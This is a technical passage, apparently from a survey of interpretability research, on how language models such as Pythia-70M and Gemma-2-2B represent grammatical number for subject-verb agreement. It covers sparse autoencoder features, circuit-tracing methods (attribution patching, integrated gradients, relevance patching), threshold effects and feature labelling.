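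The first MLP layer turns the embedding features into the three features from the gradient experiment, which also depend only on the word itself. Solinsky and Pakhomov say that 0:mlp:47 marks animate plural nouns and is partly responsible for plural verbs. The other two, 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829, mark plural nouns more generally and have nearly identical links to later features, so they may be one feature that the dictionary has split.

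At the last token before the verb, the most prominent plural-verb feature is 5:attn:966, in the output of the final attention layer. A nearly identical feature, 5:attn:993, is active in all the same contexts. Setting 0:mlp:134 to its singular value on a plural subject moved 5:attn:966 an average of 75% of the way to its own singular value in sentences with a relative clause before the verb. The effect was weaker in the opposite direction. A single attention head accounts for about 56% of the link between 0:mlp:134 and 5:attn:966.

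Another feature, 4:attn:429, promotes plural verbs only when other words separate the subject from the verb. It passes the test that 4:mlp:961 failed, because its ordinary value depends on whether the main subject is singular or plural. The subject noun affects it indirectly, through the token right after the subject (such as "that"). On that token, 2:attn:4007 is higher after plural nouns and promotes 4:attn:429, while 2:attn:1119 is higher after singular nouns and inhibits it. A plural noun therefore promotes the plural verb partly by lowering 2:attn:1119.

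The final step involves features of the unembedding matrix, labelled "wu". The feature wu:3016 raises the logits of singular verbs such as "is", "includes" and "teaches", while wu:2871 does the same for plural ones such as "are", "have" and "seem". In all the sentence sets, plural nouns affected the verb most by suppressing wu:3016, and less by promoting plural verbs. Pythia seems to predict singular verbs by default and to switch to plural ones when the subject is plural. The experiments don't show where this default comes from, because every test prompt leads up to a verb and there are no other prompts to compare them with.

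The graph also has gaps. Patching some features clearly changed the verb, yet those features had no measurable link to any other feature in it.

### Does the model mark only plurals?

English nouns usually have an ending in the plural and none in the singular, which linguists call privative marking. In a binary system, each form has its own mark, as in Italian "ragazzo" (boy) and "ragazzi" (boys). Solinsky and Pakhomov argue that language models also represent number privatively, so that "girls" has a plural feature and "girl" lacks it.

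They offer two pieces of evidence. First, apart from the longer prompts mentioned earlier, their searches in Pythia found only noun features that are higher on plurals. Second, taking a plural feature away from a plural noun changed the verb more than adding the same feature to a singular noun. They repeated the work on the embeddings of two larger models. These are the strengths of the most influential feature in each model:

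| Model and feature | Sentences | Plural to singular | Singular to plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, we:97 | Across a relative clause | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| | Across a prepositional phrase | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| | Within a relative clause | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, we:533 | Across a relative clause | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| | Across a prepositional phrase | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| | Within a relative clause | 1.10 | 0.37 |
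| Llama-3.1-8B, we:440 | Across a relative clause | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| | Across a prepositional phrase | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| | Within a relative clause | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The asymmetry holds in Gemma but not in Llama, where adding the main plural feature has a larger effect than removing it. Solinsky and Pakhomov acknowledge this exception in their results, but in their discussion they describe the asymmetry as common to all three models. Singular features are scarce in both larger models too. Across the three sentence sets, the exhaustive searches found only one, we:5548 in Llama, and only for verbs within a relative clause.

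The dictionary itself could produce that shortage. Suppose a model represents number symmetrically, with singular nouns at −1 on some axis and plural nouns at +1, and suppose 70% of nouns in the training text are singular (an invented figure). A dictionary can handle this in three ways:

- Its "noun" feature can lean towards singular, with an extra "plural" feature active on 30% of nouns.
- Its "noun" feature can lean towards plural, with an extra "singular" feature active on 70% of nouns.
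- Its "noun" feature can be neutral, with a "singular" or a "plural" feature active on every noun.

All three describe the activations equally well, but the one with only a plural feature needs the fewest active features, so training for sparsity will favour it. The dictionary would then look privative even though the model isn't. Comparing singular nouns with words that have no number, such as adverbs, could reveal the difference. If singular is only the absence of a mark, both kinds of word should have similar values along the plural direction.

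This doesn't explain the asymmetry in Pythia and Gemma. Both patches exchange the same two values, so they move the activation equally far in opposite directions. If all later processing were linear, the patches would have equal and opposite effects on the logits. The asymmetry has to come from nonlinear processing in later layers or from how the score works.

Redundancy is a plausible cause of the asymmetry in Pythia. For verbs across a relative clause, eight embedding features pass the 0.2 threshold. Their strengths add up to 3.60 from plural to singular, where 1 would be a complete flip, but only to 0.79 from singular to plural. This would happen if the later layers favoured a plural verb only when most of the plural marks were present. Removing any one mark would then have a large effect, while adding one to a singular noun would have little. The model would still have a bias towards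 singular, but in how it chooses the verb rather than in how it marks the noun. Redundancy fits Gemma less well, because only one of its features passes the threshold for sentences with a prepositional phrase, and that feature has the asymmetry too.

The verb score could also contribute. Its penalties for side effects multiply the whole score, so a disruptive patch moves the score towards zero even if it leaves every singular-to-plural ratio unchanged. If the plural prompt scores −1.5 and the singular prompt 0.5, a 20% penalty moves them to −1.2 and 0.4. The formula counts these changes as strengths of 0.15 from plural to singular and 0.05 from singular to plural, although the patch hasn't affected number. This effect is too small to explain a difference like 0.64 versus 0.21, but it could add to it. Reporting the raw log-ratios alongside the score would show whether it does.

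Solinsky and Pakhomov connect their claim to research on people. Linguists since Joseph Greenberg in the 1960s have treated the plural as the marked number, and brain studies have found stronger responses to plural nouns than to singular ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov think this asymmetry probably comes from the language that both people and models learn from. That may be right, but Llama's results suggest the asymmetry doesn't always carry over to how a model responds to patching. Even if the privative description is correct for nouns, it is also incomplete for Pythia, since 2:attn:1119 and wu:3016 are both higher when the subject is singular.

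The larger models had fewer important number features, with one dominant feature in each. Solinsky and Pakhomov take this as a hopeful sign for applying the method to bigger models, but dictionary size may partly explain the result. Relative to model width, the Gemma and Llama dictionaries are only about half as large as Pythia's 8,192-feature dictionaries, and a proportionally smaller dictionary has less room to split a plural feature into several.

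### Number features across languages

If a feature represents number in general rather than a set of English words, it should also respond to plurals in other languages. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, tested this on 23 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Turkish. They used Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built to support all 23 languages.

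The researchers trained a probe for each language and grammatical concept on activations from the middle of the model (layer 16). They also trained an SAE on the same layer and estimated how much each SAE feature affected each probe. For each concept, they then measured how much the 32 most influential features overlapped between languages. The overlap reached 50% for some concepts and was larger for concepts that more of the languages have, such as number. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

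Brinkmann and colleagues next removed features and measured how well the probes still worked. They counted a feature as multilingual if it was on the list for at least two languages, a loose criterion. Removing all of these features from Llama reduced the probes' average performance to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter reduced it to 64%, so the features shared by the most languages account for most of the drop.

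These numbers reflect what the probes use, which may differ from what the model uses. The probes also work on the sum of the activations over a whole sentence, so they can detect a plural word without identifying the subject. To test the model's own output, Brinkmann and colleagues had it translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they set a single feature to a multiple of its highest normal value. This often changed the number, tense or gender of the translation, usually without affecting the other two, but for some concepts one feature was often not enough. Some features with a large effect on a probe had no similar effect on the translation. The method usually needs values outside the normal range, so, like the first test of 4:mlp:961, it shows what a feature can do but not what it ordinarily does.

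The SAE's training text was also mostly English. If it learned few features specific to other languages, it might represent a Turkish plural with features learned from English, which would exaggerate the overlap. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) avoided this imbalance by training their transcoders on equal amounts of text in each of five languages. A cross-layer transcoder's features read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. The small models they analysed were trained on the same five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. Features in the middle layers of their 12-layer models were still the most widely shared, even in a model trained without any English, while those in early and late layers were more specific to one language. They didn't study number features,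 but their results suggest that sharing is greatest in middle layers like the one Brinkmann and colleagues chose.

Pythia's plural-verb feature wu:2871 hints at some sharing between languages even at the very end of a model. The 100 tokens it promotes most are nearly all English, but they include the French "sont" and Portuguese "são" ("they are") and the Italian "hanno" ("they have").

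## Tracing a circuit of features

The methods described so far test number features individually and then measure links between them. Marks and colleagues instead build the whole graph with one automatic procedure. Given a set of minimal pairs such as "The girl that the teacher sees" and "The girls that the teacher sees", they:

1. insert the SAEs into the model, so that every feature and error term on every token becomes a node
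2. run the model on both sentences of each pair and store all the values
3. estimate each node's indirect effect on the verb score
4. average each node's estimates over all the pairs and keep the nodes above a threshold
5. estimate the effects of the edges between the remaining nodes
6. average these over the pairs too and keep the edges above a second threshold.

Both thresholds ignore the sign of the effect, so the graph also includes nodes that push the model towards the wrong verb.

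### Making features part of the model

An SAE normally runs alongside the model without affecting it. To trace effects through features, Marks and colleagues replace each activation with the sum of the SAE's features, bias and error. This sum equals the original activation, so the model's output stays the same. But the features now lie on the path from input to output, so a backward pass gives a gradient for each feature.

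The obvious way to compute the error term is to subtract the reconstruction from the activation. But raising a feature by 1 would then add its direction to the reconstruction and subtract the same direction from the error, so nothing downstream would change and every feature's gradient would be zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating the error as a constant in the backward pass. Earlier layers could then influence the activation only through the dictionary, which loses some information, so for those layers they use the gradient of the original activation.

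Pythia-70M has 19 of these dictionaries, which together have about 620,000 features for each token. Marks and colleagues found that only about 1,900 of them are active on a typical token of ordinary text. Features that are zero in both sentences have no effect, and neither do features on the first "The", because the sentences are identical up to that point. That still leaves roughly 9,000 active features on the other five tokens.

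### Estimating thousands of effects at once

In the formula for a node's exact indirect effect, $m$ is the score, "clean" is the sentence the model runs on and "patch" is the one that supplies the new value:

$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $\text{do}(\dots)$ means that the researcher sets the node's value by hand and recomputes everything after it. Each node needs its own run, so a few hundred pairs would take millions of runs.

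Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a much cheaper estimate, which multiplies the node's change by the gradient of the score:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every node in the model. It is exact if the score changes at a constant rate as the node moves from one value to the other.

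Because the rate can vary, Marks and colleagues use integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at $N = 10$ points along the way:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}}\right) \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}), \qquad \alpha = 0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9$$

The factor $1/N$ matters to anyone who reuses the thresholds from Marks and colleagues, because without it every score would be ten times as large. They left it out of the formula in an earlier version of the paper, but both versions give the same threshold and circuit size for the main Pythia example.

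The earlier example of a neuron that adds max(0, *x* − 0.5) to the score for plural verbs also shows the effect of averaging gradients. Suppose the feature *x* is 0 on "girl" and 2 on "girls", and the clean sentence is singular. Attribution patching misses the feature, as before, and gives an effect of zero. Integrated gradients takes the gradient at *x* = 2.0, 1.8, and so on down to 0.2. The gradient is 1 at the eight points above 0.5 and 0 at the other two, so the average is 0.8 and the estimated effect is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

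| Clean value → patch value | Exact effect | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 2 → 0 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −1.4 |

When the plural sentence is the clean one, attribution patching instead overestimates the effect by a third. The errors of 0.1 in the last column come from using only ten points and would shrink with more.

Integrated gradients takes more compute because it can't handle a node and the nodes downstream of it in the same pass, since moving an early feature would also change the later ones. In Pythia-70M, the attention and MLP outputs of a layer don't depend on each other, so they can share a stage. That leaves 13 successive stages from the embeddings to the last residual stream. At ten steps per stage, each pair needs about 130 forward and backward passes.

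Estimating the effects of all the features of one stage in a single pass also means moving them all together, so a feature's estimate can include effects that it has only in combination with others. Suppose the score contains max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) and both features go from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone does not change the score. When they move together, the gradient for each is 1 over the second half of the path, so each gets an estimate of 0.5. This differs from the exact indirect effect of 0, but it is probably useful for finding a circuit, since patching features individually would miss both.

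### Where attribution patching fails

Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 inputs that had a relative clause between the subject and verb. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and error terms, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there. This difference matters for studying agreement because Pythia's first MLP layer contains the plural-noun features that the rest of the circuit depends on.

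*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) repeats Nanda's explanations for both failures. A straight-line estimate is inaccurate for the residual stream because its activations are large and go through LayerNorm, which rescales each vector to a standard size before a layer uses it. In GPT-2 Small, the first MLP layer acts as an extension of the embeddings. Swapping a noun presumably changes that layer's output a lot, and a gradient is only reliable for small changes.

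Underestimating a node's score does more damage than overestimating it, because a node that scores below the threshold is removed from the graph along with all its edges, and no later step restores it. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two classes of failure in attribution patching that produce such false negatives. An overestimated node stays in the graph and can be checked later with exact patching. This takes little compute at that stage, since a circuit of 86 nodes needs only 86 extra runs per pair. Yao and colleagues treat all gradient-based scores as hypotheses to test by intervention.

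### Measuring the edges

The nodes alone don't show how number information gets from the subject to the verb. An edge's effect is the change in the score that one node causes by directly changing another. To estimate it for an edge from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $d$, Marks and colleagues multiply three quantities:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_{u,\,\text{stop}(M)}\, d \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

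The last factor is the change in $u$, the middle one is how much $d$ responds to $u$, and the first is how much the score responds to $d$. The label $\text{stop}(M)$ means the calculation treats every node between $u$ and $d$ as a constant, so routes through other nodes don't count towards this edge.

For example, let $u$ be a plural feature in the residual stream after one layer, $d$ a plural feature in the residual stream after the next, and $w$ a feature in the output of the MLP between them. Patching changes $u$ by 2. Each unit of $u$ adds 0.4 to $d$ directly and 0.5 to $w$, each unit of $w$ adds 0.6 to $d$, and each unit of $d$ adds 0.5 to the score. If $w$ affects the score only through $d$, each unit of $w$ adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the score.

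| Edge | Change × response × value to the score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $u \to d$ | 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.4 |
| $u \to w$ | 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.3 |
| $w \to d$ | 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two edges into $d$ add up to 0.7, which is the effect of $d$. But with a node threshold of 0.5, $w$ would drop out, because its effect is only 0.3. The graph would then show $d$ with a single incoming edge of 0.4 and no source for the other 0.3. Gaps like this don't necessarily mean the dictionary has missed something.

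Treating the nodes in between as constants also determines the shape of the graph. Marks and colleagues put a dictionary on the residual stream after every layer, so an early feature affects a much later layer only through intermediate nodes, and the graph has no direct edge between distant layers. A plural feature that the model simply carries forward appears as a chain of nodes, one or more per layer. A large number of plural nodes therefore partly reflects where the dictionaries are placed.

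Marks and colleagues compute the edges into an error node with two backward passes. The first gives the gradient of the score with respect to the error. The second holds that gradient constant and differentiates its dot product with the error. The obvious method would take one backward pass for each number in the error vector, which has 512 in Pythia-70M.

The edge formula takes both gradients at the clean values, so it shares the weakness of attribution patching even when the nodes were chosen with integrated gradients. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) scores edges directly and reports that integrated gradients, which averages over several gradients, finds more faithful circuits than the single-gradient method. Both methods find most of the nodes in the reference circuits, though, so finding the right nodes doesn't guarantee finding the right edges.

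Researchers can check important edges with interventions. Yao and colleagues test whether a neuron acts through a particular attention head by changing the neuron twice, once normally and once with its route through the head's values held at the original level. In a made-up example, if the change moves the verb score by 0.5 in the first run and 0.2 in the second, the head accounts for the 0.3 difference.

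### Relevance patching

Jafari and colleagues introduced relevance patching (RelP) to match the accuracy of integrated gradients with as little computation as attribution patching. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass. The formula is the same as for attribution patching, except that a coefficient from an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation, replaces the gradient. This changes how the backward pass treats the model's nonlinear steps but leaves the forward pass unchanged.

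One change RelP makes is to treat LayerNorm's rescaling factor as a constant, which keeps the contributions of different coordinates from cancelling. LayerNorm rescales every vector to a standard size, so doubling the final residual stream would leave the output almost unchanged. Without RelP's change, multiplying each coordinate by its gradient therefore gives contributions that sum to nearly zero, even though the vector contains all the information the model uses to choose the verb.

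The other change is to the activation function inside the MLP. In Pythia this is GELU, which multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, a number that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. RelP treats $\Phi(z)$ as a constant. Suppose a patch moves $z$ from −1 to 1, which raises the neuron's output by exactly 1. GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so its gradient at −1 is −0.08, and attribution patching estimates a change of −0.17, which has the wrong sign. RelP uses $\Phi(-1) = 0.16$ and estimates 0.32, which has the right sign but is only a third of the true change because RelP, like attribution patching, relies on one end of the path. Integrated gradients with ten steps estimates 1.12.

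Errors like these may average out over a real network. Jafari and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts in which two people go somewhere, one of them gives something "to", and the model has to name the other. They correlated each method's estimates with the effects of exact patching. These are the results for the two models that Marks and colleagues studied:

| Model and activations | Attribution patching | RelP |
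|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, residual stream | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-70M, attention outputs | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-70M, MLP outputs | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-2B, residual stream | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B, attention outputs | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP outputs | 0.91 | 0.95 |

RelP helps most where attribution patching is weak. Its advantage may not carry over fully to larger models, since its correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62 in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. Attribution patching's correlations there were lower still, at 0.23 to 0.47. These correlations are for whole activation vectors, not SAE features.

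Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on agreement in Pythia-70M, using the dictionaries from Marks and colleagues and three of that paper's four sentence structures, all but the simple one. They searched for circuits with 300 samples and evaluated them on 100 others. RelP's feature circuits preserved about as much of the model's verb preference as those from ten-step integrated gradients. RelP did somewhat better than integrated gradients when they removed the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs, or built circuits from neurons instead of features.

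This is good evidence that RelP can replace integrated gradients in the later layers, but much weaker evidence for the early layers, because the evaluation left out the first third of each circuit, as Marks and colleagues' evaluation did. Early nodes often respond to particular words, which may not occur in the test sentences. The excluded part contains the first MLP layer, where the choice of method matters most. The comparison also didn't include circuits from plain attribution patching, which needs the least compute, so we can't tell how much worse that method would have been.

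*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on all four structures in Llama-3.1-8B. RelP beat integrated gradients in almost every setting, with the largest gains for neurons (the values inside the MLP, not its output). For SAE features, the gain was slight on MLP outputs and absent on the residual stream. When tracing a feature circuit, RelP will therefore probably save time more than it improves the result.

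The two papers also implement RelP differently. Arora and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants, as transcoder-based attribution graphs do, while Jafari and colleagues let gradients pass through them. With constant weights, a feature gets no credit for changing which word a head attends to. That could hide an important part of agreement, since a head at "sees" has to attend to "girls" rather than "teacher".

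Arora and colleagues also used RelP to score edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. They compared direct effects, which exclude routes through other MLP layers, with total effects, which include them. Direct effects gave better circuits, but preserving over 80% of the model's verb preference needed about 100,000 edges, far too many to read.

### How the settings change the graph

The node threshold has the most visible influence. Marks and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand, so that each graph would show every type of feature and still be small enough to label:

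| Sentences | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Within a relative clause | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Across a relative clause | 0.1 | 0.073 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The edge thresholds are about a tenth of these. Since the score is a difference in log-probability, a node with an effect of 0.1 changes the ratio of the two verb forms' probabilities by about 11%, and one with an effect of 0.5 changes it by about 65%.

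Gemma's circuit for prepositional phrases has only one node before layer 13, whereas its circuit for relative clauses has noun features from the earliest layers onwards. The threshold for prepositional phrases is almost seven times higher, which alone could explain the missing nodes, so this difference does not establish that the model handles the two structures differently. Comparing the circuits requires using the same threshold for both, or preferably repeating the comparison at several thresholds.

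Whether a feature passes the threshold can also depend on how a study combines token positions. If a feature has an effect of 0.30 on "girls" and −0.25 on "sees", the position-by-position method used for templates keeps both nodes at a threshold of 0.1. The method for ordinary text sums over positions first, so it gets 0.05 and drops the feature. Conversely, a feature with an effect of 0.06 on each of two tokens fails at both positions but passes when the effects are summed. Averaging over examples can also cancel effects. A feature that helps when the attractor is singular and hurts equally when it is plural can average to zero, which is another reason to report singular and plural attractors separately.

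Finally, the second sentence of the pair can be replaced by zeros. Marks and colleagues do this for tasks where they have only single inputs, measuring what happens when a node's value drops to 0. The two baselines pick out different features. In this invented example, the clean prompt is "The girls", the patch prompt is "The girl", and a positive effect is a shift from "are" towards "is":

| Feature | Value on "girls" | Value on "girl" | Gradient | Effect with patch baseline | Effect with zero baseline |
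|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 2.0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Word for a person | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Singular noun | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The patch baseline leaves out "word for a person" and would usually also leave out a feature that marks the start of a relative clause. The zero baseline can include such features, but it can't include "singular noun", which is already zero on the plural prompt. A circuit found with a zero baseline is therefore poor evidence on whether a model marks only plurals, unless the search also includes singular prompts.

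Arora and colleagues repeated their Llama experiments with a zero baseline, which doesn't require the other sentence of each pair. RelP again found good circuits with fewer neurons than integrated gradients needed. The researchers still scored each prompt by the difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms, so the search required the verb that would have been correct in the other sentence.

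## Reading the circuits for agreement across a relative clause

Marks and colleagues hand-labelled two circuits for sentences that begin like "The girls that the teacher sees", one with 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and one with 223 in Gemma-2-2B. They kept both small enough to label, so each preserves only about a fifth of its model's verb preference. The graphs still show where the subject's number appears in each model and which features seem to carry it to the verb.

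### The Pythia circuit, word by word

The Pythia circuit has 69 features and 17 error nodes, which Marks and colleagues sort into groups by function. Their conference slides also show which token each node acts on. In the slides, the subject has 8 error nodes, "that" has 4, and the last word of the clause has 5. The groups have the same numbers of error nodes, so each row of this table probably corresponds to a single word:

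| Word | Group | Location | Features | Error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| girls | Noun-number detectors | Embeddings, then MLP outputs and residual stream in layers 0–4 | 48 | 8 |
| that | Detectors for the start of a prepositional phrase or relative clause | Attention, MLP and residual stream in layers 2–3 | 5 | 4 |
| sees | Detectors for the end of the phrase or clause, and verb-form discriminators | Attention and residual stream in layers 4–5 | 16 | 5 |

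The slides give labels for 52 features, fewer than the 69 in the summary diagram, possibly because they merge similar features. For features on the subject noun, Marks and colleagues use broad labels such as "plural nouns" and "plural professions", but about a third of the labels name only one or two words, such as "athletes" or "doctors". An "athletes" feature does nothing in a sentence about girls, but it is in the graph because the search averages effects over many pairs with different subjects. If "athlete" were the subject of one pair in 20, the feature would need an effect of 2.0 on that pair to reach the threshold of 0.1. The graph combines features from many sentences, and no single sentence uses all 86 nodes.

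Of the 33 labels on the subject, 27 describe plural nouns and 5 describe singular ones. Three of the singular labels are for single words ("boy", "woman" and "mother"), but one covers singular professions and the other covers third-person singular nouns and pronouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov found almost no singular noun features in the same model, which suggests that their result depends partly on their dictionaries.

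The labels on "that", such as "relative pronouns" and "prepositions and relative pronouns", are harder to interpret. A feature that only detected relative pronouns would have zero effect and couldn't be in this circuit, because "that" is a relative pronoun in both prompts of each pair and patching wouldn't change the feature. Every node on "that" must therefore vary with the number of the noun before it. For example, if a feature's strength on "that" is 3.0 after "girls" and 2.6 after "girl", and the gradient is 0.3, its effect is 0.12, which passes the threshold. The label "relative pronouns" leaves out this dependence on number, though another label, "tokens after plural nouns", includes it.

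The slides show no nodes on "the" or "teacher", which suggests that little information about the number of "girls" reaches the verb through these two words. The missing nodes don't mean that the model ignores the attractor, since "teacher" is the same in both prompts.

Of the 15 labels on "sees", 8 describe plural verbs or plural noun phrases, 5 describe singular ones, and 2 describe "unmarked verb forms". An unmarked form is a verb without an ending, such as "have" or "like". English uses this form after plural subjects ("the girls have") and in the infinitive ("to have"), so a feature that promotes it may not represent plural number. The verb "be" can distinguish the two cases, because a plural-verb feature should promote "are" and an infinitive feature should promote "be".

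### Two pathways to the verb

Marks and colleagues describe two pathways through this graph. In the direct one, features that detect the number of the main subject promote matching verb forms in general. The other starts with the same noun features, but the boundary detectors move the number information to the end of the relative clause.

A plausible version of the direct pathway is the route that Solinsky and Pakhomov guessed for "The man I saw yesterday". Attention heads working at "sees" copy the plural marking from "girls", and features on "sees" then raise the logit of "have" relative to "has". The pathway through the boundary detectors probably has an extra stop:

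1. Features on "girls" mark the noun as plural.
2. Attention heads working at "that" copy the information there, where it changes the strength of the boundary features.
3. Attention heads working at "sees" pick it up from "that".
4. Features on "sees" raise the logit of "have" relative to "has".

Solinsky and Pakhomov used different dictionaries on Pythia-70M and also found both a direct route and one through the word right after the subject. Their result makes it less likely that the two routes are a product of one set of SAEs. The evidence isn't fully independent, though, because both groups studied the same model and some of the same sentences.

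The summary diagram shades each group of nodes by its total effect, which doesn't show how much of the number information flows through each pathway. The noun features belong to both pathways, so their total effect can't be divided between them. Yao and colleagues' method for testing routes through an attention head would work here too. A researcher could replace "girls" with "girl" twice, once normally and once with every activation on "that" held at its original value. The difference between the two changes in the verb score would be the part of the effect that depends on "that".

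Neither pathway explains how the heads at "sees" pick out "girls" rather than "teacher". A feature that marked "girls" as the subject of the main clause could guide them, but the search would miss it because its value would be the same on "girl" and "girls". The circuit can therefore show where number information goes without including the features that control its route.

### Number trackers in Gemma

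Like Pythia's circuit, Gemma's has noun-number detectors, boundary detectors and verb-form discriminators. Its 223 nodes are spread over 26 layers, or about 9 per layer, compared with about 14 in Pythia. The three groups also overlap more in Gemma, with some noun-number and boundary features in the same layers as the verb-form discriminators.

Between layers 11 and 18, Gemma's residual stream also has features that Marks and colleagues call noun phrase number trackers. A tracker detects the number of the noun that heads a phrase and stays active until the phrase ends. The whole string "The girls that the teacher sees" is one such phrase. The trackers promote matching verb forms at every position, but most strongly on the phrase's last word, where the model has to predict "have".

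The paper's appendix describes the trackers slightly differently, with an exception for embedded phrases of the opposite number. The published example fits that description. Feature 13561, in the residual stream at layer 12, is active on the words of plural noun phrases but not on singular phrases inside them. In the example sentence, it should be active on "girls" and "that", inactive on "the teacher", and active again on "sees".

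A "tracker" feature does not stay on by itself. Attention has to copy the grammatical number to every word where the feature is active. If the feature is off at "teacher" and on again at "sees", some attention head must have copied the number from an earlier word, such as "girls" or "that". Activity at "sees" is therefore a sign that the model has already matched the verb with the right noun phrase.

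The example sentence can't distinguish a tracker from a feature that becomes active after any plural noun, but "The girl that the teachers see" can. On the last word, a plural tracker should be inactive because "girl" is singular, while a feature for any earlier plural noun should be active because of "teachers". This is worth checking because Solinsky and Pakhomov's 4:mlp:961 followed the wrong noun in Pythia.

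Trackers may not be unique to Gemma. One of the Pythia labels on "that" is "plural nouns and attached VPs" (verb phrases), which seems to describe a tracker with a shorter range. Pythia has only six layers, which leaves much less room for a long chain of such features, so the two models may differ in degree rather than in kind.

### Overlap with other sentence structures

Marks and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that Pythia's circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases share over 85% of their features. They report the same for Gemma in the published appendix. In both models, many of the shared features detect both prepositions and relative clauses, and they conclude that the models handle the two structures mostly the same way.

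The 85% figure is weak evidence for that conclusion. Of the 69 features in Pythia's relative-clause circuit, 48 detect the subject's number and 16 act on the last word. Both structures begin with a subject noun and end with a choice of verb, so they could share all 64 of those features even if Pythia handled the middle of the sentence completely differently. The overlap would then be 93% with no shared boundary detectors. Many of the boundary detectors are in fact the same, which is much better evidence, although it concerns only a handful of features in Pythia. A separate overlap figure for those features would be more informative than one for the whole circuit.

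An overlap figure also depends on its denominator. Suppose one circuit has 70 features, another has 50, and 45 are in both. The overlap is 90% of the smaller circuit, 64% of the larger one, and 60% of all the distinct features. Marks and colleagues don't specify which percentage they use. This matters most for Gemma, because its prepositional-phrase circuit has a much higher node threshold and so keeps only the strongest nodes, many of which would probably be in the larger circuit anyway. The Pythia comparison is fairer because both circuits use the same threshold.

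Yao and colleagues provide more direct evidence by intervening on the same components in different structures. They searched for a circuit in Pythia-1B using only sentences with prepositional phrases, and found that 18 neurons and one attention head capture the main channel for agreement. They report that this circuit generalises to other forms of agreement, including relative-clause and simple sentences. This supports a shared mechanism for moving number to the verb, though it doesn't show that the model represents the boundaries of prepositional phrases and relative clauses in the same way.

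In the main text, Marks and colleagues also report less overlap with the circuits for simple agreement and agreement within a relative clause, in line with Finlayson and colleagues' earlier results. They refer readers to the appendix, which gives no figure for the overlap and mostly describes similarities. Many of the same noun-number and verb-number features appear in the simple circuit, and the within-clause circuit appears to have the same structure as the simple one. In both, features that detect the subject's number feed into features that promote a verb form.

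The design of the test explains at least part of the smaller overlap. "The parents" contains no phrase or clause boundary. In "The athlete that the managers", the two prompts differ only in "managers", so the activations on "athlete" and "that" are identical. A detector on "that" therefore has zero effect in this test, even if the model depends on it to ignore "athlete". The Pythia circuits for these two structures also use a higher threshold, which leaves out weaker features. The smaller overlap is therefore poor evidence that the model has a special mechanism for long-distance agreement.

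### How annotators label features

Marks and colleagues labelled the circuit features one at a time and then grouped them by function. To label a feature, they looked at the text on which it is most active, taken from the Pile, a large text collection. They also looked at its influence on the next word, such as the tokens whose probabilities change most when they ablate it. A label like "end of plural NPs, promotes plural verbs" draws on both kinds of evidence.

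Machine learning researchers from an online community looked at similar evidence for the Pythia features. They described each feature in words and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100. The 30 features with the largest effects in the relative-clause task averaged 62.3, compared with 52.8 for random SAE features and 30.2 for the top neurons in the same task. The ratings suggest that people see a pattern in the features more easily than in the neurons. They don't measure whether the descriptions are correct, since a wrong description can still seem clear.

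The annotators also made a systematic error, often describing what a text was about ("text about politics") and missing grammatical patterns such as "plural nouns". The researchers who labelled the circuits knew they were studying agreement, which would help them avoid this mistake but might also lead them to see grammar where a simpler description fits. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels can vary with the annotator and the task.

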